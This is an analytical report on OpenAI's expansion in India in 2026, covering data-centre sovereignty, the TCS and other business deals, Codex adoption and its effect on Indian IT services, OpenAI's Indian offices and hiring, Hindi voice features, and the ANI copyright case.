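An Indian data centre would probably not have helped. The order applied to Anthropic, which would have had to switch off its models in Mumbai as well as in Virginia. OpenAI would be in the same position in a Tata-owned building. Tata could keep the power on, but it couldn't run an OpenAI model without OpenAI's permission.

US restrictions may affect businesses even if most can manage with weaker models than the Anthropic ones covered by the order. Two weeks after that order, on 26 June, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models but, at the Trump administration's request, gave early access only to a small group of government-approved partners (Quartz, 2026). Indian customers got two of the restricted models, Terra and Luna, on local servers when Amazon began running them in India in August, nearly eight weeks after the announcement. Some of that time may have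 been ordinary preparation, but customers couldn't have had the models earlier without Washington's agreement.

American law allows US authorities to demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad, so storing data in India doesn't give India complete control over it. Zero data retention protects better against such demands than storage in India does, because OpenAI can't hand over data it hasn't kept.

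OpenAI said in Quartz that the vetting process shouldn't become the long-term default, suggesting that it disliked the American restrictions too. It has also become more careful in describing the Indian service. In February it wrote of "sovereign AI infrastructure" and "long-term domestic capability". In November Bawankule said that local processing gives businesses "more control over where supported workloads run", which is an accurate and much more modest claim.

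The claim about domestic capability is still partly right. If OpenAI left India, Tata would keep a building with a large power supply and liquid cooling, and staff who knew how to run it. It could rent the space to an Indian company such as Sarvam. But the new tenant would need its own chips, which would almost certainly be American designs subject to US export controls.

Indian officials differ in how much they expect from a foreign company's data centre. Revanth Reddy, Telangana's chief minister, welcomed the Hyderabad campus because he saw access to AI models and computing as "fast-becoming public infrastructure" and having the computers in his state as an advantage. The campus might bring Telangana jobs, investment and shorter delays, but it won't give the state a say in which models its tenants run.

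The national government has been more cautious about using foreign models itself. In early 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT and similar tools on office devices. Bordoloi (2025) illustrated the worry in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?* with the example of a senior defence official who keeps asking a chatbot about hypersonic missiles. Even if no document leaks, the chatbot's owner can infer from the pattern of questions what the ministry is thinking about. Local processing with zero retention would reduce that risk, but the official would still have to trust OpenAI to keep its promise.

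The government is therefore paying for Indian models through the IndiaAI Mission while offering tax relief to foreign cloud companies. On the day OpenAI announced its local service, Business Standard also carried a report that the government would probably push for domestic models in critical sectors. If it does, OpenAI may struggle to win the "government workloads" it mentioned in February, even with a data centre in India.

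## Business customers and software developers

OpenAI's biggest business deal in India is with Tata, whose IT services company, TCS, is supposed to give ChatGPT Enterprise to hundreds of thousands of employees. By early December 2026, neither company seems to have published how many were using it. Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, has spread quickly in India, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed the starting number of users. Codex also threatens the way Indian IT companies make money. So far their revenue is growing slowly, and TCS is hiring again after large job cuts in 2025.

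### ChatGPT and Codex at Tata

The two companies described the deal differently from the start. OpenAI announced on 18 February that the first stage of the ChatGPT Enterprise rollout would cover "hundreds of thousands" of TCS employees. A day later, Tata Group (2026) promised access to "several thousand" employees across the whole group. TCS had 584,519 employees at the end of March, so OpenAI's figure is equivalent to at least a third of TCS's workforce and Tata's to 1% or 2%.

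Both statements could be true if Tata started with a few thousand licences and hoped to add the rest later. Tata's number is the safer guide to what it had agreed to, because Tata is paying and OpenAI had more reason to emphasise the eventual size.

OpenAI and Tata also described TCS's plans for Codex differently. OpenAI wrote that TCS intended to use it to standardise how its teams develop software with AI. Tata wrote only that TCS would use it to get better results in software engineering, which could involve only a few teams.

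TCS has since told investors little about the partnership. In the April earnings call, *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026), its chief operating officer listed ChatGPT Enterprise as part of the OpenAI partnership but did not say how many licences it involved. The chief financial officer said that spending on sales events and on partnerships, including OpenAI's, had reduced the quarter's profit margin by half a percentage point. That is about $38 million, but it doesn't show how much TCS spent on OpenAI alone.

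Three months later, TCS executives didn't mention OpenAI, ChatGPT or Codex on the company's earnings call (*Transcript for Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). They talked about Anthropic, which had agreed in June to license its Claude models for 50,000 TCS employees. TCS also planned to use Claude Code, Anthropic's rival to Codex, in the teams that build its financial software, so Codex is not the only coding agent at TCS. The executives were mostly presenting that quarter's news, so the lack of any mention of OpenAI doesn't prove that its rollout had stalled.

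Microsoft is further ahead than OpenAI. More than 100,000 TCS employees had Microsoft 365 Copilot by June, according to The Pioneer's *Indian firms move from AI experimenting to core integration* (2026). Copilot has used OpenAI's models since its launch, so OpenAI may well reach more people at TCS through Microsoft than through its own licences.

Microsoft also reports that at Infosys, another large Indian IT company, 91% of the employees with its AI tools use them every month. At TCS, Microsoft says the tools have cut the time some tasks take by up to 35%. There are no comparable figures for ChatGPT Enterprise or Codex at TCS.

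TCS has reason to avoid depending on one supplier. Its chief executive, K Krithivasan, told investors in July that most businesses would use several AI models and need help choosing between them and controlling costs. TCS wants to sell that help, and it would be a less convincing adviser if it used only OpenAI's products.

### What other customers do with the software

JioHotstar, a streaming service that shows a lot of cricket, is the clearest example of an Indian company using OpenAI's models in its own product. Viewers can ask a voice assistant about particular overs (sets of six balls), Raji told Business Standard in October.

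Raji didn't explain how the system works. To answer a question about a match still in progress, it would need to do roughly the following:

1. Recognise the question, which may mix Hindi and English, and work out which over the viewer means.
2. Look up that over in the ball-by-ball record, because the model can't have learned about today's match in training.
3. Turn the record into a short answer and read it aloud.

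The second step matters most for accuracy. Without the record, a model could easily invent a plausible wicket.

OpenAI can earn API fees from JioHotstar for serving cricket fans who would never pay for ChatGPT Go. But Reliance, which controls JioHotstar, also works with Google through its subsidiary Jio, which is Google's partner in giving away AI Pro.

Cognizant, an American IT company with most of its staff in India, is both a customer and a reseller. In October it formed a group of more than 25,000 people to supply Codex and ChatGPT to its clients, according to Rediff's *Cognizant Forms OpenAI Frontier Capability Group With 25,000 Professionals* (2026). The group will start with writing software, updating old applications and using AI agents in customer service. Cognizant is also introducing OpenAI's products in its own sales and customer support to test methods before selling them.

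Some or all of those 25,000 people may already have worked at Cognizant. The company described the group as "bringing together" professionals, and more than 21,000 of its employees had already earned over 40,000 OpenAI training badges. The badges show that many employees have taken courses, but not that they are working on OpenAI projects for paying clients.

Most of the other partnerships are still only announcements. Besides JioHotstar, PhonePe and MakeMyTrip, OpenAI's February list included the payments company Pine Labs, the credit-card app CRED, the used-car dealer Cars24, the IT company HCLTech, and Eternal, which owns the food delivery service Zomato. The list doesn't describe what any of them bought. Outlook Business (2026) also lists Infosys and the payments company Razorpay as Codex partners, for software engineering and other office work, but reports no results from either.

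Raji also said that Indian delivery companies had seen good results with Codex, but he didn't name them, and OpenAI hadn't yet published the case studies. He didn't say how many Indian businesses OpenAI serves or how many employees it has helping them.

### How fast Codex has grown

OpenAI reported in February that the number of weekly Codex users in India had quadrupled in two weeks. By late May it had grown 27-fold since the start of the year, according to IANS's *Codex weekly active users in India surge 27x so far in 2026* (2026). OpenAI didn't give the number of users either time.

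Like the doubling of ChatGPT's Indian audience, these multiples show how fast Codex grew but not how many people use it. OpenAI's announcement would be consistent, for example, with weekly users in India rising from 2,000 in early January to 54,000 by late May, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's audience there, or from 200,000 to 5.4 million, which would already make Codex a mass product.

If OpenAI counted users the same way both times, the February figure covered a period of unusually fast growth. The number of Codex users quadrupled in those two weeks, which means it doubled every week. At that rate, it would have reached 27 times its January level in less than five weeks, but it took about 21. Outside those two weeks, the number grew a little less than sevenfold, doubling about every seven weeks, which is still very quick.

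Growth in India is also hard to judge without figures for growth elsewhere. Codex was spreading in many countries in 2026, and a 27-fold rise in India would be less remarkable if the worldwide number had risen 20-fold. OpenAI put India among the top five countries for "adoption" and the top ten for "engagement" but defined neither term. A top-five rank in total users would be unsurprising, since India was second in ChatGPT users, but the same rank in users per person would be impressive given India's low incomes.

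OpenAI also reported that daily interactions with Codex had risen more than 20-fold by late April. The figure for users came a month later, so the two figures don't show whether interactions per user rose or fell.

Nearly three-quarters of Indian requests to Codex involved coding, so programmers probably remained the main users. In the other requests, people used it to summarise information, draft documents, automate research and organise their work. Thomas Jeng, OpenAI's head of start-ups for the region, said that founders, researchers and students were using it as well as engineers.

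OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer multiple for India. In October Raji said only that use was growing among start-ups and large companies. He also said that nearly all of OpenAI's own employees now use Codex, including those in finance and legal teams. That is a poor guide to use at an Indian bank or retailer, because OpenAI's employees work for the company that makes the tool.

### Selling programmers' time

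India's IT services industry, which earns about $300 billion a year, grew by doing work for foreign companies at lower labor costs. Under a "time and materials" contract, the client pays for the hours worked, so a tool that reduces those hours also reduces the bill.

Suppose an American retailer pays an IT company $5 million a year for 100 programmers in Chennai, and AI lets 85 of them do the same work. At the same price per person, the retailer's bill falls to $4.25 million. The IT company would need to find about 18% more work at the new level of productivity to get back to $5 million.

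Under a fixed-price contract, the IT company would still receive $5 million and could keep the savings for a while. But when the contract comes up for renewal, the retailer will probably ask for a lower price, especially if a competitor offers one.

Krithivasan said on a call in July that TCS looks for AI savings with clients when contracts come up for renewal, and that it typically passes on gains of 10% to 15%. He said clients usually give TCS extra work in return, so total revenue doesn't fall much. He couldn't say how much of the business had already gone through this. When an analyst mentioned forecasts that a $1 trillion market could shrink by $300 billion over the next few years, Krithivasan said he saw no contraction on that scale.

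OpenAI sells Codex to IT companies, though it may reduce the hours their programmers need, and also uses these companies to reach their clients. TCS, Infosys, Cognizant and Accenture are among the firms helping it sell Codex worldwide, according to SightsIn Plus' *OpenAI Taps TCS, Infosys, Cognizant to Scale Codex AI Adoption* (2026). An IT company that refused to take part would probably lose the work to one that agreed.

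### Hiring and revenue in 2026

TCS made its deepest recent job cuts before the OpenAI deal. It had 613,069 employees in June 2025, according to Alpha Spread's *Tata Consultancy Services Ltd*. In July 2025 it said it would cut about 12,200 jobs, mainly in middle and senior management, and its headcount fell by 19,755 in the next quarter, according to The Star's *India's TCS tops revenue estimates on banking segment strength* (2025).

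Hiring has since recovered somewhat. TCS added 4,258 employees between July and September 2026, its third quarter of growth, according to Business Today's *TCS adds 4,258 employees in Q2, marks third quarter of headcount addition* (2026). That brought the total to 598,056, about 13,500 more than in March but 15,000 fewer than in June 2025.

TCS also took on 14,000 new graduates between April and June, after cutting managers. This is some evidence against the fear that AI will wipe out entry-level jobs first, but it covers only one company and one quarter, and new graduates are also TCS's cheapest employees.

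If TCS changed its mind, it could cut its headcount by tens of thousands within a year without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. About 13% of its IT staff leave each year, according to Prokerala's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). That is roughly 20,000 people a quarter.

Revenue is growing slowly at most of the big companies. The table gives their results for July to September 2026, from *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Growth is in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange rates. That effect is large this year because the rupee has fallen. TCS's revenue, for example, grew 11.2% in rupees.

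| Company | Revenue growth over a year | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | 2.8% | 24% |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21% |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| Wipro (IT services growth) | 0.6% | 16.5% |
| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% |

In October, Infosys also cut its full-year growth forecast to between 1% and 2%. But 2.8% is an improvement for TCS, whose revenue fell 2.4% in the year to March.

AI is only one possible reason for the slow growth. TCS has also blamed wars, tariffs and weak spending by airlines, shops and carmakers. Profit margins mostly held steady or improved, which suggests that the companies are not passing all of the savings from AI on to clients. Investors are less optimistic, and TCS's shares fell 35.7% between the start of 2026 and early October.

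### Does AI bring in enough new work?

The IT companies argue that AI creates work as well as removing it. Their clients have old systems and disorganised data, which someone has to fix before an AI agent can be useful. TCS's best example is a contract worth more than $800 million with SKF, a Swedish bearing maker that had not previously been a client for this work. TCS will use AI to run and modernise SKF's software and redesign how it operates. HCLTech told investors that it could "very effectively offset the AI-related deflation", meaning the fall in what clients pay for the same work.

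TCS's accounts partly support this argument. Its annualized AI revenue rose from $2.6 billion in June to $3.1 billion in September, or about a tenth of its total revenue, according to *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). That adds about $125 million to quarterly revenue, but TCS's total quarterly revenue grew only 0.5% in constant currency, or about $38 million. Revenue from everything else must therefore have fallen by nearly $90 million, a little over 1% in three months.

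In that quarter, new AI work more than made up for the loss. But the calculation is rough, because TCS may now count some of its old work as AI revenue. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) warned that the companies define their measures differently. TCS also doesn't separate work involving OpenAI from work with Claude, Gemini or other models.

The new work may not keep pace, for two reasons. First, it doesn't last as long. Krithivasan said that many AI projects take only one or two quarters, after which TCS has to win new ones, while traditional software maintenance brings in steady income for years. Second, some of TCS's gains come from "vendor consolidation", in which a client moves work from several suppliers to one, and this may only shift revenue to TCS from another Indian company.

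Employment may weaken even if revenue holds up. TCS had 0.8% more employees in September 2026 than a year earlier, while its revenue had grown 2.8%. The gap is small, and one year is too short to establish a trend. TCS hopes to have at least 1% of its staff, or about 6,000 people, working as specialist engineers in small teams that solve a client's problem with AI. These jobs are new, but there are not yet enough of them to replace hundreds of thousands of old ones.

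Krithivasan rejects the idea that AI will reduce white-collar employment overall. He expects programmers to move into work such as training and testing models. He is well placed to know what his clients are asking for, but he also has to recruit graduates and reassure shareholders, so he would be unlikely to publicly predict a collapse in such jobs.

Raji told Business Standard that OpenAI had not studied its effect on India's IT services industry. This is striking because OpenAI's economists have published detailed research on how Indians use ChatGPT, and its main partner in the country is the industry's largest company. Raji said AI could change jobs and skills much as earlier technologies changed banking, and could also create new jobs. As evidence of higher productivity, he cited the growing number of code changes that OpenAI's own engineers submit, but that number doesn't measure the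 value of the code.

He also said that AI lets smaller teams build products with fewer resources. That helps start-ups in Bengaluru but gives companies that sell the work of large teams reason to worry, particularly as OpenAI now has its own staff in India helping businesses install its technology. TCS still knows its clients' old systems far better than OpenAI does, and OpenAI needs that knowledge to sell Codex to those clients. If AI agents learn to understand the systems by themselves, OpenAI will need TCS less.

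## Offices, staff and products made for India

OpenAI now has the Mumbai and Bengaluru offices it promised in February, according to Raji, but it doesn't seem to have published an address, opening date or staff count for either. Most people it is hiring in India will sell its products or help businesses use them, and there is no sign that anyone there develops its models. OpenAI has also added Hindi voices to ChatGPT and is considering a separate version of its products for India.

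### Three offices

The two new offices were still only planned around May, when People Matters' *OpenAI hires leaders from Meta, Netflix, Google and AWS* described the company's growing Indian team. On 16 October, Raji told Business Standard that OpenAI had offices in Mumbai, Bengaluru and Delhi, so the new ones probably opened between those dates.

Some news reports in November still described the offices as planned. Raji is the better source, because he was in Bengaluru when he spoke and the later reports may have just repeated the February announcement. But he didn't say whether by "office" he meant a whole building, a few rented desks or something in between.

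OpenAI's New Delhi office began with 50 seats leased through CorporatEdge, a company that rents out managed office space, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI selects Delhi for first India office, leases 50-seater space* (2025). Neither company would comment. One of Storyboard18's sources expected AI companies to use managed space like this instead of signing traditional leases. If OpenAI did the same in Mumbai and Bengaluru, it could have moved in quickly and could leave almost as easily.

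OpenAI reportedly wanted an office in Delhi rather than in the business suburbs of Gurugram or Noida. This made sense because its first task in India was to get to know the government.

OpenAI's *Applied AI Architect*, an undated advert for a technical adviser to business customers, offers the job in Delhi, Mumbai or Bengaluru and calls for three days a week in the office, which suggests that OpenAI has office space in all three cities. A sales advert reposted by WhyNotRemote lists the same cities but calls for three office days only "for locations with an office". OpenAI may have written the sales advert before the new offices opened, or the phrase may be standard wording.

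OpenAI's careers site also labels some Indian jobs "remote", but the label isn't evidence that a city has no office. The listing for a *Senior Workplace Operations Manager* has the same label, yet the job requires working on site five days a week. The manager will run the offices in all three cities, preferably from Mumbai, and outside contractors will do much of the daily work. The duties include office openings, expansions and moves, so OpenAI probably expects its current space to change.

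### How many people work there

OpenAI hasn't disclosed its headcount in India. Raji would say only that it had employees there working across its products, and Misra wrote in November of a "talented, growing team".

The 50 seats in OpenAI's Delhi office could serve roughly 83 employees if each came in three days out of five and their visits were spread evenly. The real number could be much lower, because companies often rent space before they fill it. There are no comparable figures for Mumbai or Bengaluru.

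Press coverage has sometimes made the Indian team look bigger than it is. People Matters' list of leaders hired for the expansion includes Sachin Katti, who came from Intel to work on computing infrastructure, and Arvind KC, who oversees OpenAI's personnel worldwide. Neither seems to have a job specific to India. Besides them and Mani, the regional head, the article names seven people, who work on policy, marketing, social media, communications, business sales and start-ups.

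OpenAI also seems to be hiring far fewer people in India than in Japan. An undated list of 805 vacancies on OpenAI's careers page, probably from the second half of 2026, includes only two that name an Indian city, compared with more than 25 in Japan. The comparison is imperfect because many entries give only "2 locations" or "3 locations", and OpenAI has advertised several other Indian jobs that aren't on the list. Still, the gap is large given that India has more ChatGPT users than any other country. OpenAI seems to put its staff where customers spend the most, and Japanese companies can afford to spend much more on software than most Indian ones.

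### What the staff do

The architects are a good example of the people OpenAI wants to hire. If an Indian insurer wanted to handle claims faster, an architect would help it choose which part of the process to automate, design the connection between an OpenAI model and its records, and test a prototype. After launch, the architect would check whether employees were using the system and whether it saved time.

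An account director handles the commercial side, but the architect also has to look for chances to sell the customer more. The advert describes the job as "CTO of your book of business", or chief technology officer for a set of clients.

On 20 November, OpenAI was still looking for someone to manage these architects in Bengaluru, according to Makhana Mornings' *What global AI companies are hiring for in India* (2026). The manager would hire and coach them, decide which customers get their time, and help large companies move from trying out ideas to using them every day. If OpenAI still has to hire the manager and some of the team, its support for Indian businesses is at an early stage.

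Most of the other vacancies are commercial too:

- OpenAI's *Partner Director, India* is for someone to find customers together with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which already runs OpenAI models in India.
- OpenAI's *AI Deployment Engineer, Startups* offers technical help to important start-up customers.
- OpenAI's *Developer Marketing Lead, India* is for a marketer who can win the trust of Indian programmers.
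- OpenAI's *Strategy & Operations Lead* is for someone to help the head of the Indian business put global plans into practice.

OpenAI hasn't said what each office is for. Its careers page listed a business marketing job in Mumbai, India's financial capital, and a job managing architects in Bengaluru, the country's technology capital, where Anthropic had opened an office in February (Anthropic, 2026). Delhi is the natural place for work with the government. But OpenAI lets architects and some salespeople choose among the three cities, so the offices' roles probably overlap.

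### Is any model research done in India?

OpenAI probably isn't hiring people in India to train its next large model. Makhana Mornings pointed out that the Bengaluru job doesn't involve that work. On OpenAI's careers page, nearly all the research jobs that name a single city are in San Francisco, with a few in London and Zurich. None of these are in India, though some jobs listed with several locations could include an Indian city.

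According to the architects' advert, the job of these engineers in India includes sharing what they learn from customers with OpenAI's product, engineering and research teams, which could influence later models. Sharing this feedback is different from designing or training a model, and it wouldn't give India many people who know how to build one.

Raji said that OpenAI works with companies, including Indian ones, that provide properly licensed training data. He didn't name them or say how much OpenAI pays them.

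The engineers working on products seem to be mainly in the United States. Raji called India an Android-first market, but all five vacancies for Android engineers on OpenAI's careers page were in San Francisco or Seattle. So was a vacancy for an engineer to adapt products to different languages and countries. OpenAI could already have such engineers in India, since vacancies don't show who has been hired.

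### From policy to sales

OpenAI's first employee in India worked on policy. In June, the company announced Singh as its first managing director for the country. Constantin reported at the time that he had spent nearly 11 years at Uber, starting as head of strategy in 2015 and becoming president for India and South Asia in 2020. Before that he was a consultant at McKinsey. He was due to start at OpenAI in September and was giving interviews as managing director by early November.

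Singh is responsible for consumer growth, business customers, partnerships, operations and relations with regulators. His experience at Uber is relevant to most of these. Uber had to get many Indians to make small payments through an app while negotiating with the authorities, and OpenAI has a similar problem with ChatGPT Go.

He reports to Kiran Mani, OpenAI's managing director for Asia Pacific, who used to work on Android and Google Play in the region. Bawankule, the head of business sales in India, previously worked at Google, Disney and AWS. At AWS he sold cloud services and AI to telecoms, retail, logistics and media companies, so he already knows many of the businesses OpenAI wants as customers.

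Misra joined OpenAI in 2024 to lead its public policy and partnerships in India, after working at WhatsApp India and the caller-identification company Truecaller. By 2026 she was head of strategy and global affairs. On 17 November, according to Rediff, she announced that she was becoming head of business development for India and South Asia. She said she would build partnerships to help companies use AI and bring the technology to more people.

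The most likely explanation is that OpenAI now has much more to sell. In 2024 it first needed officials to know and trust it, but by November 2026 it needed people to find customers for its subscriptions, adverts, business licences and local processing.

The change doesn't mean OpenAI has lost interest in policy. Misra's government contacts will be useful in business development, especially if OpenAI wants public bodies as customers, and Singh is responsible for regulation as well as growth. Giving Singh both responsibilities could help OpenAI act on its promises to officials, since he controls the business. It could also make it harder for anyone in the Indian team to argue for a policy that would slow sales.

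### Hindi voices and mixed speech

OpenAI's main product work for India is on voice. Raji said that Indians' habit of talking to ChatGPT was influencing the company's plans for the country. Speech is useful for people who find it slow to type in an Indian script or can't read well. In the 2011 census, about a quarter of Indians aged seven or over were illiterate.

In October OpenAI was introducing 13 new voices in seven languages with GPT-Live-1.1, its model for spoken conversation. Raji named two Hindi voices, Neer and Leher. He said the update also improved pronunciation and made the model better at understanding people who mix languages.

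Karan MV, who helps lead OpenAI's work with developers, said users could now have a natural two-way conversation in Hindi, which is more than basic dictation. With dictation, software turns speech into text, and the user can correct mistakes before sending it. In a live conversation, the system has to detect when someone has finished speaking, respond quickly and handle interruptions. The user may not notice a speech recognition error until the answer makes no sense.

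Mixed speech makes this harder. An Indian might say "Mujhe kal ka train ticket cancel karna hai", meaning "I need to cancel tomorrow's train ticket". The grammar is Hindi, but "train", "ticket" and "cancel" are English. A system that assumes each sentence is in one language could mistake the English words for similar-sounding Hindi ones. Any system also has to infer that "kal", which can mean yesterday or tomorrow, probably means tomorrow here, because people usually cancel tickets before the train leaves.

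OpenAI is studying conversations that switch between Hindi and English, according to Raji. Most Indian users seem to write to ChatGPT mainly in English, so better support for mixing the two languages could change how they use it. Such support could also attract people who understand some English but wouldn't be comfortable writing a whole question in it.

Many Indians do not speak Hindi. About 44% gave it as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, and many others speak it as a second language, but it is much less common in the south. Raji said OpenAI would extend voice to India's other major languages, starting with the most widely used. Bengali, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil would come next if ranked by number of native speakers.

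Raji said how fast that happens will depend on the available training data. This is a reasonable constraint, but it means speakers of smaller languages will wait longest, because there are fewer recordings of their speech. Many of them also have less access to services in English or Hindi. OpenAI could pay for new recordings instead of waiting for them, though this would cost more per user than improving Hindi.

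### Android phones and weak connections

Raji also mentioned better Android apps and greater reliability on intermittent internet connections. These matter a lot outside the ten cities that have nearly half of ChatGPT's Indian users. Many people there have cheap phones with little memory, and an app that works well on a new iPhone may be slow or crash on these phones.

Voice is somewhat harder to make reliable than text. If the connection drops for three seconds, a written answer from ChatGPT arrives three seconds late, but a spoken question can lose half its words. OpenAI could reduce the problem by saving the audio on the phone and sending it when the connection returns, but the conversation would feel less live. A small model running on the phone would avoid the network altogether, but it would be weaker and might not run on the cheapest phones. OpenAI hasn't said which approach it prefers.

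Raji told Business Standard that OpenAI was discussing whether to combine this work in a distinct Indian version of its products. He gave no name, price or launch date. During his visit, the company was also reviewing about 30 products from its recent developer conference to see how relevant they were to India.

A separate version of ChatGPT for India could be smaller, start in voice mode and support more Indian languages, but it might get new features later than the main app or become a cheaper product for poorer people. OpenAI could avoid this by putting the same improvements into the main app, where they would also help people with weak connections in Indonesia or Nigeria. ChatGPT Go, which also started in India, is a precedent for this approach.

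### How well the models handle Indian languages

Raji said OpenAI is working on improvements to Hindi and mixed speech, but he gave no test results to show how well they work.

OpenAI introduced IndQA, a test of AI models in Indian languages, in November 2025. It contains 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Indian experts wrote the questions and set out what a good answer should include. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored about 35%.

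That score is low partly because OpenAI tested the questions on its own models and kept those that most of them got wrong. GPT-5 would have done better on a random selection. The score is also out of date, because OpenAI has since released several stronger models. IndQA uses written questions, so even a high score wouldn't show that ChatGPT can understand someone speaking Marathi on a noisy street.

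The obvious comparison is with Sarvam, which builds models specifically for Indian languages. IndQA wouldn't be an entirely fair test, because OpenAI chose questions that its own models had failed, so a rival of equal ability would probably score higher. A better test would use new questions from people who work for neither company and include recordings of mixed speech from different regions.

Researchers usually measure speech recognition errors by counting the words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and dividing by the number of words spoken. But some mistakes matter much more than others. If a system misses "nahin" ("not") in a ten-word request not to cancel a ticket, its error rate is only 10%, but it will do the opposite of what the speaker asked. A useful comparison of OpenAI and Sarvam would therefore also measure how often each completes the task correctly.

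## Copyright and data protection law

OpenAI won a provisional ruling in India's main AI copyright case in July 2026, but both sides have challenged parts of it. A government proposal to charge AI companies royalties could cost OpenAI far more than the case. India's data protection law will make it harder for OpenAI to serve children, though the law's main duties aren't due to take effect until May 2027.

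### The ANI lawsuit

The news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. It was the first Indian media organisation to do so, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). ANI claimed that OpenAI infringed its copyright by copying and storing ANI's articles to train ChatGPT, and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers.

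Six organisations joined the case. Groups representing book publishers, digital news publishers and record companies supported ANI. The AI start-up Flux Labs and two think tanks supported OpenAI. The court appointed two independent advisers, who disagreed on some of the main questions.

OpenAI's best answer to the claim about ChatGPT's output was that ChatGPT couldn't have memorised the 14 articles ANI gave as examples. They were from August and September 2024, but the training data for the models then in use ended in April 2024 or earlier. OpenAI also argued that copyright protects the wording of a news report, not the facts in it. On the claim about training, it relied on an exception for "fair dealing" and said that Indian law didn't cover what it did in the United States.

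On 24 July 2026, after 21 days of hearings, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using ANI's content before the trial (*ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC*, 2026). He found that ANI hadn't shown ChatGPT repeating memorised articles, and that answers based on web searches weren't similar enough to the originals to infringe. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the ruling the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright.

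ANI's choice of examples also hurt its training claim, because it hadn't identified any article that OpenAI trained on. Bansal considered the claim only because OpenAI accepted that it stores ANI's work at least temporarily during training. ANI might be able to correct the omission at trial by pointing to older articles.

### Is training a form of research?

India's Copyright Act allows fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research". Bansal reasoned that "private" use can include a company's use, since "personal" already covers individuals. He also argued that OpenAI keeps its training copies where the public can't see them. He then read "research" to include machine learning. The Act lets teachers copy material for lessons, and he thought it would be regressive to deny that exception to a robot teacher.

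He also thought the use was fair because OpenAI used the articles only for training, ChatGPT does much more than report news, and ANI had produced no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue.

This reasoning is weakest where it relies on the word "private". OpenAI trains its models to sell access to them, and ANI argues on appeal that the exception doesn't cover commercial exploitation on this scale. One of the court's advisers also thought that only a human could use a work privately. Bansal drew support from two American rulings in favour of AI companies, although he accepted that the American fair use test doesn't apply in India. The appeal judges could easily give those rulings less weight.

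His reasons for refusing the injunction were stronger. ANI could block OpenAI's web crawlers, and OpenAI said it had already blocked ANI's site. ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024, which suggested that money could compensate for any harm. An injunction would affect millions of ChatGPT users in India.

### Does Indian law cover training abroad?

Bansal readily decided that a Delhi court could hear the case. Indian copyright owners can sue where they do business, ANI has its main office in Delhi, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT to people there. OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which send disputes to courts in San Francisco, but ANI was suing as a copyright owner, not a customer.

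Whether India's Copyright Act applies to the training is a much harder question. Everyone agreed that the Act has no force outside India. Bansal treated training as a chain of events that begins when OpenAI accesses an article from India and sends it abroad, and ends with storage in America, the "terminal step". He reasoned that if only the last step counted, any infringer could avoid Indian law by moving its servers abroad.

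OpenAI challenged this finding on 21 November, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). The company argues that merely accessing content doesn't breach copyright. This is a good argument because anyone may read ANI's free website, so if the copying happens in America, the only step in India is legal.

The precedent Bansal used isn't a close match either. In 2022 the same court held that the messaging service Telegram couldn't escape Indian copyright law by keeping its servers in Singapore. But people in India were sharing copied material on Telegram, whereas OpenAI's training copies stay on its own servers. One of the two advisers agreed with OpenAI on this point, noting that Getty Images had dropped a similar training claim in Britain because the training took place elsewhere.

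OpenAI won the ruling but could still benefit from challenging it. If the appeal judges decide that training isn't fair dealing, the argument about territory could defeat ANI's training claim. That argument would protect OpenAI more than Indian companies such as Sarvam, which couldn't use it for models they train in India.

### Offices and servers in India

OpenAI's new offices make little difference to whether an Indian court can hear the case. Bansal relied on ANI's location and OpenAI's Indian users, neither of which depends on OpenAI having staff in the country. The offices matter more for enforcement, because a court can much more easily put pressure on a company that has managers, customers and income in India.

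Local processing could matter more, because it puts a copy of an OpenAI model on Indian servers. India's Copyright Act prohibits importing infringing copies, so if the model contains recognisable parts of ANI's articles, ANI could argue that OpenAI imported an infringing copy, even if it trained the model abroad.

Courts elsewhere disagree about whether a model can be an infringing copy. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that an image model wasn't an infringing copy because it didn't store its training pictures. ANI would also need much better evidence of memorisation than it had in July.

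Training models in India would be a bigger legal risk for OpenAI than running them there, because if it trained a model at the Tata data centre, it could no longer say that the copying happened abroad. OpenAI has spoken only of running its models at the data centre, and the case gives it a reason not to train them there.

A two-judge bench was due to hear the appeal on 5 December 2026. The appeal decision may not end the case, because Bansal wrote that his findings would have no bearing on the final outcome.

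OpenAI could easily afford ANI's $7.5 million licence, but losing the case would encourage other publishers to ask for licences too. A hundred licences at that price would cost $750 million. Most publishers would probably get less than a national news agency. OpenAI could exclude some of them from future training, though removing their work from existing models would be much harder.

### The royalty proposal

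The government may settle the question of payment before the courts do. On 8 December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a committee's plan called "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment". Under the plan, AI developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and owners couldn't refuse but would be owed royalties fixed under the law, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Because access must be lawful, developers presumably couldn't use pirated books or get around a paywall.

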